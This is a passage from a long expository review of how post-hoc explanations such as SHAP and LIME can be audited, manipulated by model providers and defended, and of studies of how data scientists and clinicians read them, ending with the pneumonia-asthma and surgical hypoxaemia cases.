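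The argument doesn't apply when everyone involved wants the same thing. Bordt and colleagues consider post-hoc explanations useful for debugging, for scientific exploration and for a company developing a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. If SHAP ranks a patient's ID number as the most important feature, the developers gain nothing by hiding it. Having many possible explanations even helps them, because each may expose a different fault.

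In medicine, the parties' interests only partly align. A vendor and a hospital both want patients to do well, but the vendor also wants to sell its software. If the model misses a dangerous case and the patient's family sues, the vendor and the hospital may have opposing interests.

### What an auditor can check from the explanations alone

How much an auditor can find out depends mainly on what the provider lets her see.

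| What the auditor has | What she can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| People's data, decisions and explanations | Whether the explanations fit the decisions | Whether the provider calculated them from the model |
| The ability to run the model | Her own explanations, the effect of changing a feature, outcomes by group | How the provider built the model |
| The code and training data as well | The encoding, the settings, the effect of retraining | Which of several defensible explanations to prefer |

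In the first row, rejected applicants might pool their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many letters they would need to check the explanations. They treat an explanation as a simple rule plus the region where it is supposed to hold, such as "we refuse applicants under 30 with debts above $20,000". Letters from other applicants in that region can prove the rule wrong. If the region covers one applicant in 1,000, a collection of 5,000 letters will include only about five from it.

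The auditor wants to estimate what share of the explanations are bad, meaning that they are wrong for more than a fraction $\gamma$ of their region. If every region covers at least a share $\lambda$ of all cases, a sufficient number of cases is, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_2$ is the error she accepts in her estimate, and $\epsilon_1$ is how far she lets the threshold $\gamma$ vary. Suppose she sets the threshold at 10%, lets it vary between 5% and 15%, and accepts an error of five percentage points. The formula then gives about 400,000 cases if the regions cover one case in 1,000, and about 400 million if they cover one in a million.

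Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also proved that no auditing method can avoid this problem. Unless the number of cases grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, there are models and explanations for which any given method fails at least a third of the time. With many features, the regions can become tiny. In an artificial dataset they constructed, a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the cases, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

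These are worst cases, and rules that cover many people in a small table of data can still be checked. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that the theorems don't cover SHAP, because a list of SHAP values doesn't come with a region or a rule. This hardly helps the applicants, because "Age +15" implies nothing about anyone else's decision, so they can't easily use other people's letters to contradict it.

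If the bank has to disclose the exact prediction and the average, the applicants can check the total and see that 12 + 3 + 5 doesn't make 35. They can't do this if they are told only that they were refused. Even a correct total doesn't prove that the bank ran SHAP, because invented values can also add up correctly.

### Running the model

An auditor who can run the model can calculate her own SHAP values. She should choose the background data herself, because a provider could choose data that hides a feature's effect, as the data from the geriatric ward hid the effect of age. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report their background data and value function. An auditor needs both to reproduce a provider's SHAP values.

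The auditor also needs the data in their original form. Hwang and colleagues consider audits in which the vendor has already grouped the data into its own age bands and racial categories, and they recommend extending audits to data preparation. In practice, the auditor should be able to enter an age of 30 and let the vendor's software convert it.

Bordt and colleagues go further and say that with this access "the explanations are useless", since the auditor can test the decisions directly. To find out whether a lender disadvantages a group, she can run the model on applicants she has selected and compare the results:

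| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |
| Would repay | 750 | 600 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 540 (72%) | 432 (72%) |

The invented lender fails *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates across groups, but meets *equal opportunity*, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. SHAP can't determine which of these matters, so the auditor has to decide. The second test needs data that may not exist, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. But neither test depends on the lender's encoding, background data or explainer, so an auditor with her own record of each applicant's race can still compare approval rates by race if an explanation merges two categories.

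A provider's explanations can still be of some use to an auditor. If the auditor's SHAP values differ from the provider's under the same settings, the difference is itself a finding. Honest explanations can also reduce an auditor's work. *XAudit* (2022) studies how many times an auditor has to query a model with and without explanations. Its worst-case results are pessimistic, but in its experiments every type of explanation significantly reduced the average number of queries. The paper leaves auditing with incorrect explanations to future research, although an auditor has to worry about them when the provider is uncooperative.

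An examiner with access to the code and training data can check the encoding and retrain the model with other settings. Bordt and colleagues doubt that many examiners have the staff to do this for a system built by a large team. Even then, the examiner may find that every setting was reasonable and that another reasonable setting would have ranked a different feature first.

### Defences against manipulation

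Carmichael and Scheirer developed a way for an auditor who can only run the model to detect concealment. The auditor collects real cases that the provider is unlikely to have used in training. For each case, the software compares the model's output with its outputs for the most similar cases. It flags unusual outputs as suspicious and can use these flags to correct the explanation. On several real datasets, the method detected concealment from both SHAP and LIME and revealed the hidden features.

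However, they tested it against only one known form of concealment. It looks for odd outputs from the model, so it would not detect merged racial categories or background data chosen to make the model look good, where the outputs are genuine. It may also raise false alarms, because a model with a sharp cut-off gives different outputs for very similar patients even when nothing is concealed. Concealment that affects only a few cases is harder to detect because it produces few odd outputs.

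Other defences restrict the explainer to more realistic cases. Carmichael and Scheirer report that a version of SHAP comparing each person with similar people mitigates manipulation, but it is unclear whether this version keeps SHAP's properties and explains as well as the original. A constrained version of LIME also helps, but experts have to write the constraints by hand, and this version doesn't accept continuous data such as blood pressure.

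In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's SHAP value by its LIME value. On the COMPAS data, the product exposed the hidden feature in more tests than either method alone. But they didn't test it against concealment designed to defeat the combination, so the gain may disappear once a provider knows the two methods are being combined. The product is also a poor explanation, because it is positive when both methods give a feature a negative value, and the products don't add up to the prediction.

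Auditing an explanation doesn't help if the auditor examines a different model from the one that makes decisions about customers. *ExpProof* (2025) addresses this problem for LIME explanations with cryptography. The provider publicly commits to one set of model weights and explanation settings without revealing the weights. Each customer then receives a proof that the explanation came from that model and those settings. The proof rules out a substituted model or a made-up explanation, but it doesn't rule out misleading settings, because a provider can commit to them and still produce a valid proof.

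A glassbox model removes some of these choices. If a bank publishes the curves and pair terms of its explainable boosting machine, every applicant can add up the terms and compare the total with the prediction. Invented curves would soon fail this test because the same curves must reproduce every applicant's prediction. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this. The bank would still decide how to group ages and which of two correlated features to include.

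## Studies of data scientists and clinicians reading explanations

Publishing a model's curves, or a correct list of SHAP values, helps only if readers understand them. Researchers have tested whether they do with data scientists, who build and check models, and with clinicians, who receive the predictions. The studies measure four outcomes, and a change in one doesn't always come with a change in the others.

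| Outcome | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Whether people can say correctly what a chart shows |
| Trust | How far people say they trust the software |
| Reliance | How far its advice changes their decisions |
| Accuracy | Whether their final decisions are right |

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 60% chance of survival, sees that the software predicts 40%, and lowers her estimate to 50%. She has relied on the software, even if she tells a researcher that she doesn't trust it. If 65% of such patients survive, the software's prediction made her estimate less accurate.

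### Planted faults in the data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied the shap package and InterpretML's additive models. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built six common problems into an exercise that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000.

Eleven data scientists each got the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one of the two tools, assigned at random. Six read the curves of an InterpretML model, and five read SHAP charts for a LightGBM model of almost the same accuracy.

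| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly working hours into blocks of 30 | 3 of 11 |
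| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model, based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues credited participants with noticing a problem if they showed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more tests. Even by this generous count, the average participant noticed only 2.5 of the six problems. The two problems that most participants noticed were ones a data scientist could spot without a chart, including the use of training data from 1994. Participants noticed the four faults in the data only 11 of a possible 44 times.

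The altered ages are the most telling case because the explanations did show the fault. The model's predictions jumped at age 38, and a careful reader would have asked why people of 38 were predicted to earn so much more than people of 37 or 39. One participant saw the jump in the InterpretML chart and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test used the same altered data, so the agreement proved little.

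On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed there was a reason for showing them. Two participants, however, made little use of the tools, one because he or she couldn't work out how SHAP had arrived at its numbers.

### Charts with the wrong feature names

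Eleven people are too few to compare the tools, so Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. The survey used the same data and models, but showed participants prepared charts instead of letting them run the software. About half saw manipulated charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared most influential.

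People who saw InterpretML's charts correctly answered more multiple-choice questions about them than people who saw SHAP's. They also reported more confidence in their understanding and less mental effort. This was true for both the genuine and the manipulated charts.

The manipulation made people less confident that the model was reasonable, as it should have, and InterpretML users ended up more sceptical than SHAP users. But the manipulation had no detectable effect on their confidence in the explanations or on how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model above the midpoint for readiness. One person who saw manipulated SHAP charts wrote that they made "actual sense" and gave a plausible account of why a married, college-educated person in a full-time job would have a high income, but that account didn't describe what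 the model was doing.

The researchers also asked participants what the score on each chart's axis represented, for example a feature's share in one person's prediction.

| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
| Overall importance | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

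The scoring was strict and the survey took 44 minutes on average, so someone who wrote "SHAP value" may have understood more than they typed. The answers in the last column are harder to attribute to strict scoring, because many of these people thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. A data scientist who makes this mistake could read a SHAP value of +0.84 as an 84% risk.

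More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience was only weakly correlated with lower confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and the model (−0.27), though Kaur and colleagues call these correlations strong. Experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence, so a hospital can't assume that a senior data scientist will catch errors that a junior one misses.

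InterpretML's advantage also calls for some caution. Three of the six researchers had helped develop the package, although they registered their main comparisons before analysing the data. The two groups also saw different models and chart styles. For single predictions, SHAP users saw a force plot, which lines up the features' contributions along one bar. One participant in the earlier exercise asked whether they were supposed to measure it with calipers. The waterfall plot, which gives each feature its own row, might have done better.

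This is an early result, and current versions of both packages need to be tested separately. The difficulty probably remains, though, because the charts still show a quantity that most people have never encountered. A chart can make a fault visible, but the reader has to suspect that something is wrong and check the data again.

### Physicians given advice with and without reasons

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation makes physicians more likely to follow a computer's advice. The participants were 32 physicians from the intensive-care and anaesthesia department of a hospital in Vienna. For each of 59 critically ill patients, the physician read the records and estimated the patient's chance of survival, then saw the computer's estimate, made a second estimate, and decided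 whether the patient should get an intensive-care bed.

The physicians believed that two different artificial-intelligence systems were advising them. In fact, both displayed the same predefined estimate for each patient. One of them added a chart of the most influential factors, and chance decided which system a physician saw for which patient. The researchers measured reliance as

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{second estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{advice}}$$

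The doctor who went from 60% to 50% after seeing 40% has a weight on advice of 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight on advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Median trust, out of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Accuracy of the estimates | Not reported | Not reported |

The physicians said they trusted the system more when it gave explanations, and this difference was statistically significant, but the small difference in how much they relied on it could easily be due to chance. They rated their trust from memory, at least seven months after the experiment, so the ratings may partly reflect a general belief that explanations are good.

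The chart increased physicians' trust even though it contained no information about the prediction. It mixed real and fictional factors, and the researchers had generated all its values at random. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how physicians would react to genuine SHAP values. Some physicians questioned details of the chart, and a correct one might have persuaded them more.

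Laxar and colleagues chose the number of physicians to detect a difference of 0.2 in the weight on advice, so they may have missed a smaller effect. The physicians also had little time to study a chart, since they typically spent about three hours on the 59 patients, or three minutes per patient.

The advice itself did affect the physicians' estimates. In 30% of cases they didn't change their estimate, and in the rest they typically moved halfway toward the software's. The median change was four percentage points. According to the researchers' statistical model, raising a patient's estimated survival chance by that much, from 51% to 55%, would raise the chance of getting a bed from about 50% to about 64%. Yet at the end of the session, the physicians rated their overall trust in the software at only 4 out of 10.

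### SHAP alone and SHAP with a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tests something closer to what a hospital might install. It compares a result alone, a result with SHAP, and a result with SHAP and an explanation in clinical terms. The study varied the order of the versions (counterbalancing) so that practice or tiredness would not favour one of them.

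Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when they got the clinical explanation. Their ratings of the software improved at each step:

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| "I felt very confident using the system", out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.30 | 3.49 |

This is a good result for SHAP. The plot alone accounted for about two thirds of the total gain in usability and three quarters of the gain in confidence. Trust, satisfaction and usability also correlated with acceptance, whereas Laxar and colleagues found that trust rose and reliance stayed the same. The random values in Laxar's charts and the time pressure may explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

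Acceptance measures reliance, so it can't show whether the clinicians made better decisions. It would also have gone up if they had accepted more bad advice along with the good. The comparison did not include the clinical explanation without SHAP, so a hospital can't tell whether the SHAP plot is still needed when clinicians have the text.

Clinical text shown with SHAP values can also mislead doctors. For example, the text next to a kidney test's SHAP value might say that failing kidneys strain the heart. This is medically correct, but the model may have learned only an association. A doctor who finds the text convincing is agreeing with its author, and she may wrongly assume that the model reasoned the same way.

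Some of the benefit may come from using words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and reports how the prediction changes. Members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more. Most of this advantage disappeared after accounting for format, and the only clear difference left was between Occlusion-1 in text and SHAP in a chart. A hospital whose staff struggle with SHAP could therefore try writing the same values out in sentences before looking for another method.

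### What clinicians say about competing explanations

Interviews with small groups can uncover misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss, though they can't measure how much an explanation changes decisions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed the participants three explanations of the same prediction, a patient's risk of a sudden worsening of heart failure.

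The first was a SHAP bar chart. The second was a table of *counterfactuals*, altered versions of the patient's data that would lower the predicted risk. The third was an anchor, in this case a rule with two laboratory values.

| | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Average rank | 1.26 | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| People who found something unclear | 7 | 6 | 4 |
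| People who said it helped them judge when to trust a prediction | 11 | 12 | 7 |

The clinicians liked SHAP because they could take in the bars at a glance. Many also said the chart matched their experience, since it gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. Haas and colleagues report a similar result from *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a 2025 study in which ten clinicians preferred SHAP to two alternatives because it seemed simple. The study itself warns against generalising from such a small group.

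SHAP was popular even though some participants didn't fully understand it. Seven of the 15 were unsure about something in the chart, such as the units, and one cardiologist didn't know what a SHAP value was. A short explanation from the interviewers cleared up most of the confusion, which suggests that brief training could do the same in a hospital.

Other misreadings are more worrying because the clinicians didn't notice them. Nine of the 15 said the SHAP chart gave them useful information about the prediction's accuracy. It can't, because SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong. Four saw the chart as a guide to treatment, and one of them would have used it to decide on doses of medication and to look for causes such as anaemia. Looking for anaemia is harmless and may be wise, but a large SHAP value for haemoglobin doesn't show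 that raising haemoglobin would help the patient.

Clinicians were quicker to see this danger with the counterfactuals. One cardiologist said the table might lead somebody to order a blood transfusion wrongly, just to raise the haemoglobin value, and that a sodium level in the table was incompatible with life. Several people also mistook the three altered versions of the patient for three points in time. A counterfactual explicitly describes a changed patient, so a doctor can recognise when the description is absurd. Doctors reading a SHAP value may imagine a changed patient without noticing that the value doesn't describe one.

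All of this concerns a single patient. Two senior cardiologists had checked beforehand that the case and its explanations were clinically plausible. This was sensible for an interview study, but it means that nobody saw SHAP produce an implausible explanation. Haas and colleagues built their model from only 173 sets of laboratory results and say it isn't fit for clinical use.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked what happens when two methods explain the same prediction differently, which is common on real data. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. In one example, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second method didn't include it among its three factors.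 In another, both methods listed the vital sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

The clinicians weren't much bothered by this as long as the alert itself was accurate. After an alert, they go to the bedside and examine the patient anyway, and they consider many things the software doesn't take into account. One senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation wasn't great, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong.

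This is a reasonable way to treat an alert, since the next step is the same whichever vital sign the software lists first. It wouldn't be reasonable for a doctor who wants to use the list to choose a treatment, or for a bank that must give an applicant reasons for its decision. The condition "as long as the alert is accurate" is also hard to apply on the ward, because a nurse who gets an alert doesn't yet know whether it is correct. Rahman and colleagues showed only correct predictions, and they recommend studying cases in which the software's prediction conflicts with what clinicians expect.

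Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. Comparing an explanation with their own thinking can help doctors catch some errors, such as when an explanation for a suspected infection leaves out the patient's fever. But agreement is weak evidence that the prediction is right, because even the model that Bordt and colleagues trained on random diagnoses had sensible-looking explanations.

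Clinicians in the interviews also thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff, and that everyone would need them less once they had seen the tool perform well. They wanted explanations to be short and optional, with trends over time instead of single readings, and some asked for a measure of how certain the prediction was. SHAP values don't include such a measure, so developers would have to calculate it separately.

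### Approval ratings

Many papers that present a new clinical model end by reporting whether a few clinicians liked its explanations. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, did this for a system that detects irregular heartbeats. The system passes the largest SHAP values to a language model, which writes a report from them. Of 12 practising cardiologists, 11 agreed that the report increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using it.

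These answers are encouraging for the developers because they show that the cardiologists don't reject the format. They don't show that the reports are correct, that the cardiologists understood them, or that the reports would help anyone detect more dangerous heartbeats. Laxar's physicians also gave higher trust ratings to a system with an explanation, even though the explanation's values were random. To interpret the ratings, the researchers would need a comparison, such as reports based on shuffled SHAP values. If cardiologists trusted those just as much, the 11 out of 12 result would reflect the reports' writing style.

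The sample is also small. Even if the 12 were a random sample of all cardiologists, 11 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share between about 62% and nearly 100%. Khalid and colleagues describe the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation, although they say in their introduction that it demonstrates a significant gain in diagnostic confidence.

In the 2026 paper *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one hospital gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60. The paper warns that these scores aren't evidence of clinical benefit.

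People can also want an explanation that they don't understand. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for the care of people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The tool displayed the SHAP values of its model's three features in a force plot. Eight of the clinic's 28 staff answered a survey. All eight preferred predictions with explanations, and seven said that they wouldn't use a tool without them, but their answers also showed some uncertainty about what the explanation meant. In response, the developers replaced the force plot with a bar chart and added sentences about each feature.

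Counting how often people open an explanation doesn't measure whether they understand it. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a 2026 study of software that plans nurses' shifts, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the SHAP explanations after an hour of training. Those who looked more often were more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study didn't test whether the nurses read the explanations correctly.

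Such surveys are still better than no evaluation. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiology studies. Almost half didn't evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 publications and found ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five studies and showed no significant change in three. In the other two, it rose or fell depending on the explanation. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it.

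The count of five to three is weak evidence. The ten studies used different measures of trust, seven of them concerned medical images, and all had a moderate or higher risk of bias. The one positive study that used SHAP didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part. The search also ended in March 2023, before Laxar and colleagues published their experiment. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that more trust isn't always better, because software is sometimes wrong.

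### Noticing a wrong prediction

Explanations are supposed to protect patients mainly by helping doctors notice wrong predictions. Only studies that include wrong predictions can test whether they do.

An invented example shows why average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose doctors must make a yes-or-no decision about each of 100 patients, and explanations make them more likely to accept the software's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

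| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that doctors follow | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong advice that doctors reject | 60% | 20% |
| Right decisions if the advice is correct for 80 patients | 76 | 80 |
| Right decisions if the advice is correct for 60 patients | 72 | 65 |

With the better model, the explanations improve the doctors' decisions, even though the doctors catch only a third as many of the model's mistakes as they do without explanations. With the worse model, the same behaviour does harm. A hospital that tested the explanations only while the model was working well would not discover this until the model got worse, for example because the patients changed or a laboratory switched its equipment.

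In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran and Festor (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulations in which software gave safe or unsafe recommendations, along with one of four types of explanation. Unsafe recommendations attracted much more attention than safe ones, so the physicians seem to have noticed that something was odd. But they didn't look appreciably more at any type of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. There was also no correlation between how useful they said the explanations were and how much they looked at them.

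This is evidence against the idea that doctors who doubt a recommendation will use the explanation to check it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a physician may need only a glance at a bar chart, and where physicians look doesn't show whether their final decision was right. It is another reason to doubt studies that only ask clinicians whether an explanation was useful.

Two studies in Rosenbacke's review, both by Naiseh and colleagues, suggest how explanations fail in practice. The first found that physicians and pharmacists sometimes skipped explanations because they were too long, contained nothing new or delayed the decision. Others misunderstood the explanations, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. The second study involved 41 practitioners and decisions about chemotherapy. The practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations,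 but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. The study found the same pattern as the invented table, but not its exact numbers.

Some evidence also favours explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists read X-rays. Marks on the image showing what the advice was based on improved the diagnoses of the physicians without special training in radiology, but not those of the radiologists. The marks didn't noticeably change either group's confidence in their own diagnoses, so accuracy can improve without a change in confidence, just as trust rose in Vienna without an increase in reliance. However, the title of Gaube's paper limits the benefit to correct advice.

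According to Rahman and colleagues, *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) also had a favourable result, in which an explanation interface helped novices avoid mistakes. Both results fit what the Australian clinicians said about junior staff. An explanation can direct an inexperienced reader to the right part of an image or record, where an expert would have looked anyway.

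Haas and colleagues describe an experiment with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the software most. Radiologists who saw the heatmaps made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only the software's output, but they also overruled the software less often when it was wrong. An evaluation that reported only average accuracy would have supported using the heatmaps without revealing this danger.

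Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images. The experiment found that adding explanations to the software's recommendations might do more harm than good in some situations, possibly because the mere presence of an explanation persuades people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to predictions and explanations, write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood".

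A radiologist can check a heatmap or a mark on an X-ray by looking for a fracture at the marked spot. A doctor who reads "kidney test +3" in a list of SHAP values can check that the kidney result is correct, but not whether +3 is the right amount. SHAP should therefore be most helpful for catching errors in the data, such as a mistyped result, and least helpful when the data are right and the model has learned something false.

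Before installing a tool, a hospital can test whether SHAP charts help its doctors catch errors. It could give them past cases with known outcomes, including some in which the model was wrong and some with a deliberately mistyped value, and show the chart for a random half of the cases. The hospital would learn more by counting how many errors of each type the doctors catch with and without the chart than by asking whether they like it.

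## Case reports and reviews of explained clinical models

Kaur and colleagues planted the faults in their exercise, so they knew what a careful reader should find. Developers of a clinical model don't know its faults in advance, and they have to notice an odd pattern in an explanation, work out where it came from and decide whether it could hurt patients.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

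In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

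The project also tried a method that learns readable if-then rules. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of other pneumonia patients die, while patients with asthma die in 20% of cases at home and 5% in intensive care. If nearly all the asthma patients go to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of about 5% for them. A model trained on those records will learn that rate, but the decision to send someone home depends on the 20%, which the records don't contain. Using the model to make that decision would therefore keep asthma patients out of the intensive care they need.

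The method would have learned the same rule if asthma really did protect people from pneumonia, so the rule alone doesn't show that it is misleading. Somebody had to know that asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous and that hospitals treated these patients differently.

The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women also got more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive or zero.

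Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a forerunner of the explainable boosting machine on data from the same project. The dataset had 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model had 46 curves and 10 pair terms, and its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

The curves also showed that the model predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the model. The heart rate curve was almost flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded value in that range, apparently because staff had entered normal heart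 rates as 0.

Some patterns were harder to interpret, such as the jumps in predicted risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of health insurance could explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat people over 85 differently. They also list other possible causes, including overfitting and correlation with other features. The model's curves can't show which explanation is right, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation for almost any jump.

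Fixing the asthma term also takes judgement. Developers can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but they can't estimate from the data how much it should raise it, because hardly any of the asthma patients went untreated. If they remove the feature and retrain the model, it may learn part of the same pattern from correlated features such as wheezing.

The case is often used to argue for glassbox models, but it doesn't include a comparison with SHAP. A plot of SHAP values for asthma might have revealed the same pattern in a neural network. The developers would have had to look for it, though, since a feature that applies to few patients tends to rank low on a chart of average importance.

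Reading every curve also becomes impractical in a large model. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the top six for each of three patients. For one patient, all six were drugs used in cancer treatment, which together more than quadrupled the odds of return. They inferred that the cancer might not be responding to treatment, but stressed that the model does not identify such causes. Another pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among the thousands of terms that nobody reads.

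### Low blood oxygen during surgery

The most favourable case for SHAP comes from its own developers. *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) presents Prescience, a system that predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen is about to fall too low. An earlier version, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017), reports that the researchers trained and tested a boosted tree model on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals, and counted an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower as too low.

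In one example, the system puts a patient's odds of low oxygen in the next five minutes at 2.4 times the normal odds. It explains this as a product:

$$0.75\times1.4\times1.9\times1.2\approx2.4$$

A normal pulse multiplies the starting odds by 0.75, small breaths by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9, and all other factors together by 1.2. These effects multiply because attributions that add in log-odds multiply in odds. Odds multipliers seem easier to read than a list of log-odds. An anaesthesiologist can also check the patient's breathing within seconds.

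Five anaesthesiologists tested the system on recordings of past operations. They estimated the risk of low oxygen in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during surgery. Each had the system's help for about half of the tasks, so that nobody judged the same case twice. The table gives the AUROC.

| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen at any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
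| Low oxygen in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors' predictions improved a great deal. But the doctors saw the predicted risk together with its explanation, so the number alone may have produced the whole improvement. To isolate the explanation's effect, the researchers would have needed a third condition in which doctors saw only the number.

The last column shows that a doctor who ignored the explanations and copied the system's number every time would have done better than the doctors with the system did on average. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when doctors moved away from the system's prediction, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations evidently didn't enable them to recognise when to overrule the system. But doctors in a real operating room can also see the patient, which might make their corrections more useful.

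The paper also estimates that if anaesthesiologists currently anticipate 15% of low-oxygen episodes, the system might help them anticipate 30%, or about 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. This much larger claim extrapolates from five doctors and an assumed starting point. Lundberg and colleagues add that many of these episodes may be preventable, because 20% of the risk prediction comes from drugs and settings that anaesthesiologists control. This inference assumes that factors important to the prediction also cause the episodes.

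The model's curve for the oxygen concentration in the patient's breathing gas illustrates the danger. Predicted risk rose when the concentration was below 40%, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the routine use of about 30% may be harmful. But predicted risk also rose at high concentrations, which they acknowledge could be due to confounding, for example if doctors turn up the oxygen for patients who are already in trouble. As in the asthma case, treatment would then be a sign of how ill the patient is. If confounding affects the high end of the curve, it may also affect the low end.

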